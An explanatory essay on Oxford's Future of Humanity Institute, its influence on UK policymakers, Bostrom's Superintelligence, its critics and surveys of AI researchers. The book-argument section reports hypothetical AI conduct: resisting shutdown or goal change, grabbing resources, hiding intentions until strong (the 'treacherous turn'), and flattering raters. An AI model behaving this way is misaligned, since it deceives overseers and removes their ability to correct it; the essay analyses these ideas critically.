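# Why Oxford's existential risk philosophers were heard by policymakers more than by machine learning researchers

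## The Future of Humanity Institute and its two audiences

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group in the Faculty of Philosophy at Oxford University. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects, including threats to them. Its members came to regard advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as one of the gravest dangers to humanity and warned about it publicly. Members of Parliament, civil servants and United Nations officials asked them to explain the danger, but many researchers in machine learning (ML), the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data, ignored or dismissed the warning. By the time the institute closed in April 2024, some of its former members had moved into government and AI companies.

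An existential risk is a risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose most of its long-term potential. A nuclear war would count only if civilisation never recovered. Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly all domains. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend. The institute's central worry about AI was that a superintelligence with the wrong aims might be impossible to stop or correct.

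The institute's reason for putting existential risks above nearer troubles came from an argument Bostrom published in 2003, before the institute opened. If what matters is the total amount of good there will ever be, there seems to be a strong reason to settle the universe quickly, because it has room for an enormous number of worthwhile lives. But a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of that total, while extinction would lose all those lives, so even a small cut in the chance of extinction is worth more than a large gain in speed. Someone who doubts that value adds up in this way can still think extinction is worth preventing, but may not think that preventing it outranks everything else.

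### Money, people and subjects

The fullest history of the institute is its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, written by one of its own researchers (Sandberg, 2024). Sandberg warns that the account "will not be unbiased, nor complete". Its sums, dates and headcounts are probably safe to use, but the passages on how much the institute achieved need outside support, because a colleague's account is a poor source on failures of influence.

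FHI's first money came from James Martin, a writer on computing who had turned to philanthropy. In 2005 he gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, and a small portion of it paid for Bostrom's group. The money reached FHI through what is now the Oxford Martin School, which funds research across the university's departments. Sandberg puts the School's support at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and a further £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014. The reinsurance company Amlin added £0.9 million for joint work on the dangers of a whole industry relying on the same catastrophe models. Private donors supplied most of the rest.

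FHI became much richer after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* sold well in 2014. Its researchers won $1.8 million in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the same risks, and the European Research Council awarded €2 million for work on decisions under deep uncertainty. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant was about three times the combined total from the Martin School, Amlin and the early private donors. Much of it went unspent because the Faculty of Philosophy first lacked the administrative capacity to hire and then froze hiring.

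FHI grew from three salaried researchers and a director in its early years to around 40 staff just before the pandemic. It began largely with the ethics of human enhancement (drugs or technologies that might make people cleverer or longer-lived) and moved towards global catastrophes. AI became its main subject after 2009, when a chapter on AI that Bostrom had planned for a book on existential risk grew too long for the book. The institute hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. It then added a biosecurity team and, in 2017, a programme on AI governance, which became its largest team and left the university in 2021.

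The institute deliberately brought mathematicians, economists and computer scientists together with philosophers. But it was part of Oxford's philosophy faculty, and Sandberg complains that it was nearly impossible to arrange a senior post for anyone from another discipline. The institute therefore had great trouble appointing an established computer scientist, even though it wanted computer scientists to take it seriously.

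### The pull towards policy

Under its director, Ian Goldin, the Martin School asked its institutes to go beyond good papers and explain how their research could change the world, which Sandberg calls the "so what?" question. The School was happy to support policy outreach worldwide by institutes that had an answer. FHI's assigned role within the School was to look ahead for long-term, overarching issues, which gave it something to say to governments that the more specialised institutes did not have.

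The pressure suited people who were already inclined that way. Sandberg describes an ethos of working on what was important rather than what was accepted or fashionable, then taking the results to whoever could use them, including policymakers. He says the institute played down credentials, mainstream acceptance and "the normal academic game". A group with those habits can still do well in Whitehall, where few people will ask which journals it publishes in, but it is likely to have a harder time in a field that keeps close track of who has published what.

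### How a select committee hears an expert

Outside experts often reach Parliament through a select committee, a cross-party group of MPs or peers that investigates a subject and publishes recommendations. According to House of Commons (2022) guidance for witnesses, the committee usually chooses a topic and issues a call for evidence listing the questions it wants answered. Anyone may reply in writing. The committee then invites some people to answer questions in person, normally in public, and publishes a report. The government should respond within two months, but the committee cannot make anyone follow its recommendations.

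Much of the selection of evidence happens out of sight. *Good Evidence* (Geddes, 2023) describes it using interviews with 26 MPs and 24 parliamentary officials. Written evidence can run to 500 or 600 pages for one inquiry, and MPs mostly skim it or rely on a briefing from staff. The staff sort it, giving most weight to who sent it. They also consider why the sender might have written and how the material will be received politically. They check references when they have time, but they have little of it, and they treat a known organisation as shorthand for credibility. One MP described the difficulty: "is this academic group at this university really the cutting edge? I don't know". An Oxford address is valuable in those conditions.

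Unlike written evidence, oral evidence is by invitation only. MPs engage with it directly, and the people drafting the committee's report tend to prefer quoting it. A committee may invite a witness because a written submission interested it or because there is a gap to fill. In an earlier count by Geddes, 8% of witnesses were academics, while 37% came from the civil service and public sector. Committees also look for disagreement. Training slides for researchers from UK Parliament (2021) include experts with different opinions among the people a committee needs to hear. An unusual view can therefore help someone get invited, but the invitation does not mean that the committee shares it.

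### The eight people Parliament invited

Sandberg names eight staff members whom Parliament invited to present, but he doesn't give their disciplines, the dates or the committees. The table adds their disciplines.

| Invited to Parliament | Field | Work connected with FHI |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Philosophy | Founder and director |
| Toby Ord | Moral philosophy | Senior research fellow, author of *The Precipice* |
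| Allan Dafoe | Political science | Set up the AI governance programme |
| Gregory Lewis | Medicine | Biosecurity research |
| Cassidy Nelson | Medicine and biology | Co-led the biosecurity group |
| Owen Cotton-Barratt | Mathematics | Research fellow, led a training scheme for young researchers |
| Michael Osborne | Machine learning | Co-author of a study of jobs and automation |
| Michael Cohen | Machine learning | AI safety research |

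So two of the eight were philosophers. Some of these entries are better supported than others. Edge's *Toby Ord*, a profile on a science and ideas website, describes Ord as a moral philosopher, and Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Cassidy Nelson*, a staff biography from her later employer, lists a medical degree and an Oxford doctorate in biology. The entries for Dafoe, Lewis, Cotton-Barratt and Cohen are based on how people in the field generally describe them, not on a parliamentary record. Philosophers would be a majority only if at least three of those four entries were wrong.

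Osborne complicates any simple division between philosophers and engineers. He appeared before the Commons Science and Technology Committee on 28 June 2016, during its inquiry into robotics and AI. The witness list in the committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) gives him as Dyson Associate Professor in Machine Learning at Oxford, with no mention of FHI. Outside his field, he was best known for his work with Carl Frey, which produced the much-repeated figure that 47% of jobs may be at risk from automation. That work began under a Martin School programme that Sandberg counts among the institute's projects. Sandberg can fairly claim Osborne as a colleague, but Osborne gave evidence as an ML researcher.

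Nelson gave evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning on 3 February 2021 as co-lead of FHI's biosecurity group (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2021). The inquiry was about how the country plans for risks in general. MPs or peers therefore heard the institute on AI fewer than eight times, although it was invited to Parliament eight times.

### Access, influence and standing

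Access is one of three easily confused kinds of success that an expert can have with an audience. It means being invited to advise, testify or brief. Cotton-Barratt had it on 24 May 2016, when the Commons committee that heard Osborne a month later called him for its robotics and AI inquiry. FHI and three allied organisations had also submitted joint written evidence. According to FHI, he urged governments to take a global view of AI and to avoid policies that implicitly assume a clear upper limit on its future capabilities. UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2016) appears to place him on a separate panel from the computer scientists, with Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons. If so, the committee treated the institute as a source on the social consequences of AI and relied on others for the science.

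Influence here means a traceable effect on what a report, strategy or law says or does. Ord wrote a six-page contribution on existential risks for the United Nations' 2020 Human Development Report, which counts as influence on the report's contents, whatever any government later did with it. Giving evidence to a committee is not by itself influence. Commons reports list at the back everyone who submitted evidence, and according to House of Commons guidance, being listed does not imply agreement with the conclusions. Universities tend to blur the distinction between access and influence. Oxford Martin School (2016) announced within a week of the robotics report's publication that its academics had contributed evidence, which was true but showed only that they had access.

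Standing is the weight an audience gives to a person's word on a subject. In 2021 Penny Mordaunt, then Paymaster General, said that the government had to keep up with the research of bodies such as "the Oxford Institute on the Future of Humanity", meaning FHI. *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a paper from FHI's sibling institute at Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, quotes her remark, which the Centre had its own reasons to welcome. The remark is evidence that FHI had standing with one part of one government. It would have carried no weight with an ML researcher deciding whether FHI's arguments about AI were sound.

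### How an ML researcher earns a name

Machine learning researchers earn their standing mainly through conference papers. Journals matter less than in most sciences because the field moves quickly and its large annual meetings, such as NeurIPS, ICML and the smaller UAI, publish full peer-reviewed papers. Authors submit a paper without their names, and several reviewers judge whether the idea is new, whether the mathematics holds and whether the experiments support the claims. After the authors answer the criticisms, a more senior researcher recommends acceptance or rejection. Most submissions are rejected. Reviewers often recognise a well-known laboratory's work, but they are meant to judge a paper without first asking who wrote it, whereas a committee's staff start with that question.

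After a paper is accepted, researchers often release their code so that others can run the method and check whether it works as advertised. They also test it on benchmarks, shared sets of problems with an agreed way of scoring. The best-known example is from 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in a competition to label photographs. Its error rate was about 15%, compared with about 26% for its nearest rival. Many people in computer vision had been sceptical of neural networks, but this result was very hard to dispute. As other researchers build on a method, they cite it, and its originators gain a say in what the field treats as a serious problem.

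FHI's early output fitted this system badly. Between November 2005 and July 2007, by Sandberg's count, the small institute produced 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters and five books, but its main subject in those years was the ethics of enhancement, and little of this work would have reached ML researchers. The later warnings about superintelligence raised a harder problem. Researchers had no superintelligent system to run and no benchmark score to beat, so the case had to rest on argument. Sandberg recalls that AI practitioners doubted there was "any real science to AI safety". Partly in reply, and partly because the work interested them, FHI's members began to attend AI conferences regularly and to publish there.

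## Bostrom's Superintelligence and its critics in computer science, 2014 to 2016

FHI was discussing advanced AI with computer scientists well before Bostrom's book on the subject came out. In January 2011 it held its first conference explicitly about AI, the Winter Intelligence Conference, where Demis Hassabis spoke. Hassabis had recently co-founded DeepMind, a London company that aimed to build general-purpose AI and that Google bought in 2014. According to Sandberg, an early manuscript of Bostrom's book circulated among attendees. In September 2013 the institute hosted a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where the keynote was given by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook.

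Hassabis and Russell had plenty of other places to speak, and they would hardly have come to Oxford if they had thought FHI's questions were silly. So at least some leading people in the field were interested in those questions before the general public had heard of them, though speaking at a conference did not commit them to the host's opinions.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States in September, and became a New York Times bestseller. In an interview, *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom said he had wanted to draw attention to the idea that success in AI might be the most important event in human history and might carry an existential risk. He had also wanted to make enough progress on the problem for readers to see specific research projects they could take up. Much of that research would need computer scientists, so their opinion of the book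 mattered to him.

### The argument of the book

Bostrom had worked out the foundations in an earlier philosophy paper, *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he takes "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. An agent can have that skill whatever the end is, so he concludes that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning something the agent wants for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, after the perpendicular axes of a graph. For example, an extremely intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on one island, or about making as many paperclips as possible.

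Bostrom argues that a machine could be clever enough to be dangerous and still care only about making paperclips. A common first objection is that such a machine would also be clever enough to see that paperclips don't matter. One of Bostrom's answers comes from David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, the machine could learn everything about what matters and still not care. Bostrom does not want to depend on Hume, so he also borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. He may well be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner, and skill at planning is the only kind of intelligence Bostrom's argument requires.

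The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that it does not cover how easy it would be to give a machine any particular goal, so a reader can accept it and still expect the machines people build to have decent aims. He also thought that a simple goal such as counting sand would be easier to build in than human-like values, but this is an engineering claim and much more open to challenge than the thesis. Armstrong, who also worked at FHI, defended a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He argued that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as mathematical idealisations and as physical machines.

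Bostrom next argues that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so very different machines would probably pursue the same ones. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. The paperclip machine will make more paperclips if it keeps running and keeps its goal, so it has a reason to stop anyone switching it off or changing that goal. It also has a reason to acquire metal, energy and computing power, because they would help it make more paperclips. The machine that counts sand has much the same reasons.

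Neither machine needs to hate people to endanger them, because people use resources that it could use and might try to switch it off. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, reports that Bostrom invented the paperclip example to stop people from picturing a superintelligence as a particularly clever human. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two defenders of the argument still had to explain that they worried about human extinction as a side effect of something else the machine was doing, not about a machine that suddenly "wakes up" and wants to kill everyone.

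These shared aims are only tendencies. Bostrom allows that an agent might change its own goals, for instance to show a bargaining partner that it will keep its word. The reasoning also has a gap that philosophers have since tried to fill. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. The obvious account is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more probable, but he does not assume that this or any other existing account can support Bostrom's conclusion.

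Bostrom thought that people who gave a machine bad goals might not get the chance engineers normally have to find and fix their mistakes. A machine about as good as people at AI research could help to design a better one, which could design a better one again, and AI might quickly go from human level to far beyond it. One system could then gain what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody could stop it.

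A machine might also hide its intentions while it is weak. Bostrom describes one whose goal is to please its sponsor, and which works out that it could do so most fully by turning the sponsor into a grinning idiot. It hides this plan while the sponsor, who would object, could still interfere, and carries it out once it is strong enough. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn. Before the turn, the machine behaves just as a well-meaning one would, so a long record of good behaviour in tests does not show that it is safe. This argument was awkward to put to machine learning researchers, who settle most disputes by running the system and looking at the results.

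Bostrom's conclusion could be wrong for several reasons, such as the AI's goals turning out right or the transition being slow enough for people to correct them. But because he thought extinction would be so bad, he only had to persuade readers that its probability was not negligible. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book for the journal *Futures*, Brundage (2015) thought that the case for concern succeeded. He worked on science policy at Arizona State University and had commented on drafts of a survey paper by Bostrom, so his review is weak evidence of how computer scientists who did not know FHI received the book.

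### Neil Lawrence on intelligence and data

Neil Lawrence, then a professor of machine learning at the University of Sheffield, wrote a long reply to the book in 2016. He had noticed that politicians, physicists and business leaders were taking their ideas about AI from it, and that many of them assumed it was about machine learning. Some of his objections to the book's argument are much stronger than others.

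Lawrence began with Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as something that outperforms people across the board. He could not find a definition of intelligence itself in the book, so he offered his own: using information to take decisions that save energy in pursuit of a given task. To show why a definition matters, he compared intelligence with precision in engineering. Machine tools have long made parts for more precise machine tools, which is a kind of self-improvement, but nobody fears that lathes will become infinitely precise, because engineers can measure precision and know that physical limits constrain it. Without a measure of intelligence, Lawrence argued, we cannot say where a self-improving machine would level off.

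The complaint is a little too strong, because Bostrom's 2012 paper does define intelligence, as the skill at planning described above. But no one could use that definition to measure a machine, and Lawrence was right that talk of an intelligence "explosion" requires some quantity that grows explosively.

Lawrence also doubted that one machine could beat people at everything. He estimated that a human brain computes at an enormous rate but can communicate only about 100 bits per second, whereas computers can share their results about as fast as they produce them. He suspected that much of our social and emotional intelligence developed because we have to guess what other people are thinking. If so, a machine without that limit might be unable to match us there, and improving it in one respect might make it worse in another. But this conjecture gives little reason to think the paperclip machine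 would be safe, because a machine could be poor at sympathy and still be dangerously good at engineering.

Lawrence's deeper argument is about uncertainty. Small errors in a forecast grow as it reaches further ahead, so extra computing power makes a long-range weather forecast only slightly more accurate. Human society is at least as hard to predict as the weather, so even a vastly more intelligent machine could not predict the future clearly beyond some point. That would limit how far it could out-plan everyone else, which the idea of a decisive strategic advantage depends on. Lawrence accepted, however, that the limit probably lies far above human ability, and Bostrom's argument only requires a machine far enough ahead of humans to gain that advantage.

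Lawrence and Bostrom disagreed most sharply about goals. In Lawrence's experience, the objectives that programmers give to learning systems work for narrow tasks, such as sorting pictures into categories, and do not resemble the "final goal" of a whole mind. Even the simplest person balances many conflicting goals, he argued, so a machine that pursued one simple goal at any cost would be worse than us in an important respect and would not be superintelligent. The disagreement was partly about the meaning of "intelligence", which Lawrence takes to include good sense about goals and Bostrom deliberately does not. The paperclip machine would not be superintelligent in Lawrence's sense, but it might be just as hard to stop.

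The same difference lies behind a smaller dispute about paperclips. Bostrom imagines a machine told to make at least one million of them. Because it can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, it keeps making and checking them, and uses up the world's resources. Lawrence replied that the intelligent response to uncertainty is often to wait and avoid wasting energy. Waiting makes sense for anyone who has other uses for the energy, but Bostrom's machine has no other use for it and so no reason to save it.

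Lawrence thought the book's most serious omission was data. Neural networks had not worked well in the 1990s, and he thought they worked in the 2010s mainly because researchers had much more data and computing power. Much of the data was personal. Companies could already use it to predict people's behaviour without anything like superintelligence, and governments could already respond by reforming the rules on who may hold and use data. Lawrence feared that images of Armageddon would distract people from this. He gave officials a more immediate problem than Bostrom did and a more practical response to it, though his point does not refute Bostrom, since a government can worry about both.

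### Objections to Bostrom's expertise

Some of Lawrence's criticism concerned Bostrom's competence. He thought parts of the book showed a lack of experience with putting real systems to work. He also disliked how Bostrom used technical terms such as "Bayesian agent", meaning an agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. Such terms make an argument look rigorous to a general reader, but a specialist who sees one used loosely starts to distrust the rest. If Lawrence was right, the same pages could have raised Bostrom's standing with officials and lowered it with researchers.

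Lawrence also had a practical worry that Bostrom discusses which lines of research society should speed up or hold back as if researchers knew where each would lead. He compared AI research to a voyage of exploration whose captain does not know which continent he will reach, and concluded that people who propose regulation need to work closely with the people doing the research. But he welcomed philosophers to the debate, and FHI responded to his criticism by inviting him to give a seminar, which he did.

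Other computer scientists were kinder. In a public lecture, Wilks (2019), who had spent his career getting computers to handle language, credited the book with raising important questions about intelligent machines and how they might go wrong.

Meanwhile Bostrom's fame was growing outside the field. In the autumn of 2015, soon after he had spoken at the United Nations, the New Yorker ran a 12,000-word profile of him and Foreign Policy magazine named him a Global Thinker. The University of Oxford's *Spreading the word about 'existential threat'* described both as a good fortnight for the institute. An irritated researcher who thought the book unsound might well have felt that this attention belonged to people who build AI.

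Bostrom (2015) complained in *A Difficult Topic* that many senior intellectuals were unaware of recent thinking about superintelligence and tended to reduce a complex new idea to a familiar cliché. The replies about machines "waking up" relied on such clichés, but Lawrence had read the book and still disagreed.

The rudest remark came from an anonymous fellow of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American society, who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, quoted the remark in an MIT Technology Review article in September 2016. He later said he should not have quoted it and apologised to Bostrom, who accepted the apology. The article was mainly about a poll, which started a more useful argument.

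### Two polls of AI researchers

Etzioni wanted to replace an earlier poll whose results Bostrom had used in the book. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that poll, a short questionnaire given to four groups in 2012 and 2013. One group came from a 2011 conference organised by Vincent Müller, a philosopher at FHI. A second came from two conferences FHI had hosted in Oxford on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like a person's. The other two were a Greek professional association and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI.

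In their survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence", a term they coined for a machine that could match or outdo a typical person in most jobs. They avoided established terms such as "artificial general intelligence" because some researchers would have reacted to the label itself. Respondents gave the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that such a machine would exist. They also divided 100 percentage points among five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

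| Group | Invited | Responses | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance | Average probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek Association for AI | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 18% |

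The groups agreed fairly well about dates and much less about danger. On average, the AGI group considered existential catastrophe three times as likely as the most-cited authors did. The two conference groups supplied 115 of the 170 responses, or 68%, so they dominate the combined figures in the bottom row. Müller and Bostrom report the differences between groups, but most people saw only the combined figures, which gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 and a 31% chance that the outcome would be bad or extremely bad. The most-cited authors alone put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 21% and the chance of a good or extremely good one at 60%.

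The published dates for the most-cited authors also differ. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, a summary by a group that studies AI forecasts, takes its figures from Bostrom's 2014 book and gives 2040 as these authors' median year for a 50% chance. The later paper gives 2050. The difference does not change the general picture, but it shows that a single year is weak evidence when only 29 people answered.

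A low response rate matters most if the people who did not respond think differently from those who did. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher famous for his attacks on AI, refused to answer what he called a biased questionnaire and said of talk about imminent superintelligence: "It shows no understanding of the failure of all work in AI." Müller and Bostrom tried to check for bias by pressing 28 people who had not replied, but only three then responded, far too few to show whether the sample was biased. Although philosophers ran the survey, 107 of the 170 respondents gave computer science as their main discipline and only 20 gave philosophy.

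The numbers soon became garbled. Sophos' *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an existential threat* (2015) seems to have reported an average probability of 18% as a share of experts. The average could be 18% if every expert saw an 18% chance of catastrophe, or if most saw none and a few were nearly certain. Neither case would imply that one in five believed in the threat.

Müller and Bostrom's own summary is slightly loose too. They concluded that the experts thought superintelligence was likely to come in a few decades and quite possibly bad for humanity. But they had asked about the good and bad effects of high-level machine intelligence, which need only match a typical person in most jobs, so some respondents may have been thinking of unemployment.

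Etzioni's poll was much simpler, with only one question. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the AAAI sent it to 193 of its fellows on his behalf in March 2016, and 80 (41%) replied. Etzioni named Bostrom as having defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, then asked when we would achieve it. Nobody chose the next 10 years, six (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years and 20 (25%) chose never. Etzioni regarded 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon. His article ran under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

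But Etzioni had not asked the experts in his poll whether superintelligence was a threat. Dafoe and Russell made this point in the same magazine, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Allan Dafoe was then a political scientist at Yale and would soon set up FHI's AI governance programme. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, so Etzioni was in effect counting him among the unworried. Bostrom would have been in much the same position, since he wrote in *Superintelligence* that the survey medians gave too little weight to late arrival. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that most people who expect severe climate damage in more than 25 years still consider it a threat. They added that Etzioni could have used the same answers to announce that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

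The two sets of answers are consistent. The most-cited authors in the earlier survey gave a 50% chance of a machine as good as a typical worker by 2050, and a 50% chance of something far better within 30 years after that. Anyone with those opinions in 2016 would have chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll. Even the AGI group, whose median for the lower threshold was 2040, would mostly have had to choose it, because the 25 years ended in 2041.

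The answer "never" is harder to compare. A quarter of Etzioni's respondents chose it, but only 4% of those in the earlier survey said the chance of high-level machine intelligence would never reach 50%. Some of the gap must come from the higher threshold in Etzioni's question. Some may come from the people he asked, and the mention of Bostrom may also have led a few of them to answer "never", but nobody has separated these effects.

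Dafoe and Russell also chose a favourable number. They reported that more than half of the most-cited authors who replied saw at least a 15% chance of an outcome that was "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". This was better evidence about danger than anything in Etzioni's poll, but it came from 29 people and combined ordinary harm with extinction. On average, these respondents gave existential catastrophe alone an 8% chance. That is still a frightening figure for a technology people were trying to build, and quoting it would have been enough to make their case.

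Etzioni replied on 2 November 2016. He apologised, agreed that claims about the risk should rest on data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and defended his poll as a source of new data. He did not explain how answers about when superintelligence would arrive could show that experts saw no threat.

Far more machine learning researchers answered direct questions about extinction in later surveys, including a series that FHI researchers helped to start, but the dispute over wording continued. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, objected that asking people for the probability of extinction already promotes the idea that AI might cause it. He has a point, since someone who had never considered the matter may write 5% just to avoid writing zero. But Etzioni did not mention extinction in his poll,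 so he could not find out whether researchers feared it.

### The objections a decade later

The objection that superintelligence was too far away to discuss has aged worst. Within ten years of Etzioni's article, language models could write working programs and answer questions on nearly any subject. Sandberg notes that later surveys of researchers have typically found shorter timelines. Bostrom once thought his respondents' dates were on the early side, but now writes on his website that the birth of superintelligence is "presumably not very far off".

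Lawrence's point about data has held up much better. Developers built language models by training neural networks on enormous quantities of human writing, which is close to the method he had accused Bostrom of overlooking. Bostrom had written at length about whole brain emulation, or copying a human brain in software, but progress did not come that way. Lawrence was also right that nobody would write a single final goal into these systems. Eric Drexler, an engineer at FHI, made a related criticism in 2019, arguing that many useful AI systems would not need to be agents with goals of their own.

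Language models also cast doubt on Bostrom's guess that human-like values would be harder to build in than a simple goal. A model trained on human writing learns a lot about what people value without any programmer having to list it. But learning what people value doesn't ensure that a model will act on it, and the orthogonality thesis is about this difference. Developers usually then train their models to give answers that people rate highly. This might teach a model to answer honestly, or to give whatever answers please the raters, which is uncomfortably close to Bostrom's story of the sponsor.

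Little has happened to strengthen or weaken Lawrence's argument about the limits of prediction since he made it. We still can't tell from better language models how far ahead a superintelligence could plan in a world full of people reacting to it, or how quickly machines would go from human level to far beyond it. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave only a 5% chance that this step would take two years or less.

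Bostrom's lack of engineering experience matters more for some claims than for others. He could argue that a clever agent can have a foolish goal without any such experience, but he needed a good deal of it to judge which goals would be easy to build into a machine. That judgement now looks like one of the weaker parts of the book.

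## Nick Bostrom before the House of Lords AI committee, 2017

On 10 October 2017, three years after *Superintelligence* came out, Bostrom gave evidence at the first hearing of a House of Lords committee on AI. He appeared with the computer scientists Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton, who was co-chairing a government review of AI in Britain, and Michael Wooldridge, who headed Oxford's computer science department. UK Parliament's transcript records a friendly conversation about health records, driverless cars and Canadian research funding. Nobody used the word "superintelligence" or mentioned human extinction.

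People from FHI had appeared before parliamentary committees at least twice by then. Bostrom spoke to the Lords committee on digital skills in July 2014, the month his book appeared in Britain. That committee was asking whether the workforce was ready for a digital economy, so it had little reason to recommend anything about superintelligence. Cotton-Barratt's appearance before the Commons science committee in May 2016 was closer to FHI's main subject. According to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *AI in the UK* (2018), the Commons committee concluded that it was too soon for specific rules on AI and recommended a standing commission to examine its implications. Neither conclusion depends on Cotton-Barratt's point that governments should not assume a ceiling on what AI will be able to do. There is little to suggest that either man's access gave him influence.

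The 2017 inquiry was a better opportunity. The House of Lords had appointed the committee to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of AI. The committee heard 57 witnesses and received 223 written submissions, including one from FHI.

### The same questions to three witnesses

The peers had given the witnesses the questions in advance. The table summarises what each of them said on five subjects.

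| Subject | Bostrom | Hall | Wooldridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next ten years | Better search engines, perhaps self-driving cars; also surveillance and autonomous weapons | Gains in health and knowledge; also biased data, unaccountable algorithms and lost jobs | Personalised health care and new products; also systems that cannot explain their decisions |
| General AI | Current systems lack common sense; how far that will change in a decade is an open question | Nothing yet mimics the human brain, though some systems beat people at particular tasks | No substantial progress, and not in sight |
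| Jobs | AI may not be the main cause of job losses within ten years | More jobs in the long run, but hardship for people such as truck drivers | Losses will come, and new technology companies could offset them |
| Personal and health data | Better care matters more than squeezing out every penny | People should control their own data, and small firms need access to data too | Existing law is good, but many organisations apply it badly |
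| Regulation | No general AI law now, but an early commitment to the common good | Companies need to be accountable for their algorithms | No general AI law; look at areas such as health and insurance |

Bostrom had written a book about the end of humanity, but his answers did not clearly set him apart from the other two witnesses. His list of risks was a little darker than theirs, and Hall complained that most of his examples were "pretty negative". However, he was the calmest of the three about jobs. He thought that companies moving work abroad, or Amazon putting shops out of business, might eliminate more jobs over ten years than AI would. He therefore advised the government to help displaced workers in general, not just those displaced by AI.

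Bostrom gave his most careful answer when Baroness Grender asked whether Britain might one day regret selling National Health Service (NHS) patients' data too cheaply. He said it depended on what a company wanted the data for. If it only needs a large set of chest X-rays to train a program, the NHS's records may soon lose their value, because other countries have X-rays too, and China had just put between one and two million health records online for free. But a company that wants to give British patients ongoing medical advice needs continuing access to their records, so the NHS could bargain with it for years. He added that patients might gain more from quicker diagnoses than from a higher price, and that the NHS could require companies to publish what they found.

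This was useful advice that an economist could also have given. It probably helped Bostrom's reputation with the peers, but it gave them no reason to worry about extinction.

The computer scientists were not always better forecasters than Bostrom. Wooldridge described himself as "more bullish than Nick" about driverless cars and thought they could plausibly be on British motorways within five years, but they were not in ordinary use there by 2022. Bostrom's forecast has held up better. He said only that ten years might be enough for them to start to have an effect.

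### The exchange on general AI

Viscount Ridley, a science writer, asked about the claim in Wooldridge's written evidence that there had been essentially no progress in general AI. Wooldridge said he meant the Hollywood dream of conscious, self-aware machines that could hold a conversation like the one in the room. He said the real advances of the past decade were all in narrow tasks, such as recognising faces, where a program can learn from many examples of right and wrong answers. He accepted that general AI might be possible, but said it was "not in sight at the moment".

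Wooldridge's view of conscious machines, even if correct, did not refute Bostrom's warning about dangerous ones. The paperclip machine could do harm by planning well, whether or not it was aware of anything. But the point about narrow tasks was a problem for Bostrom. If each success so far had been in a single well-defined task, there was little evidence that anyone was on the way to a machine that could beat people at nearly everything.

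The forecast "not in sight" looks worse now than it did then. By the end of 2022, anyone with an internet connection could have a long conversation with a language model on almost any subject. That fulfilled the conversational half of Wooldridge's Hollywood dream, but people still dispute whether such a model could ever be self-aware.

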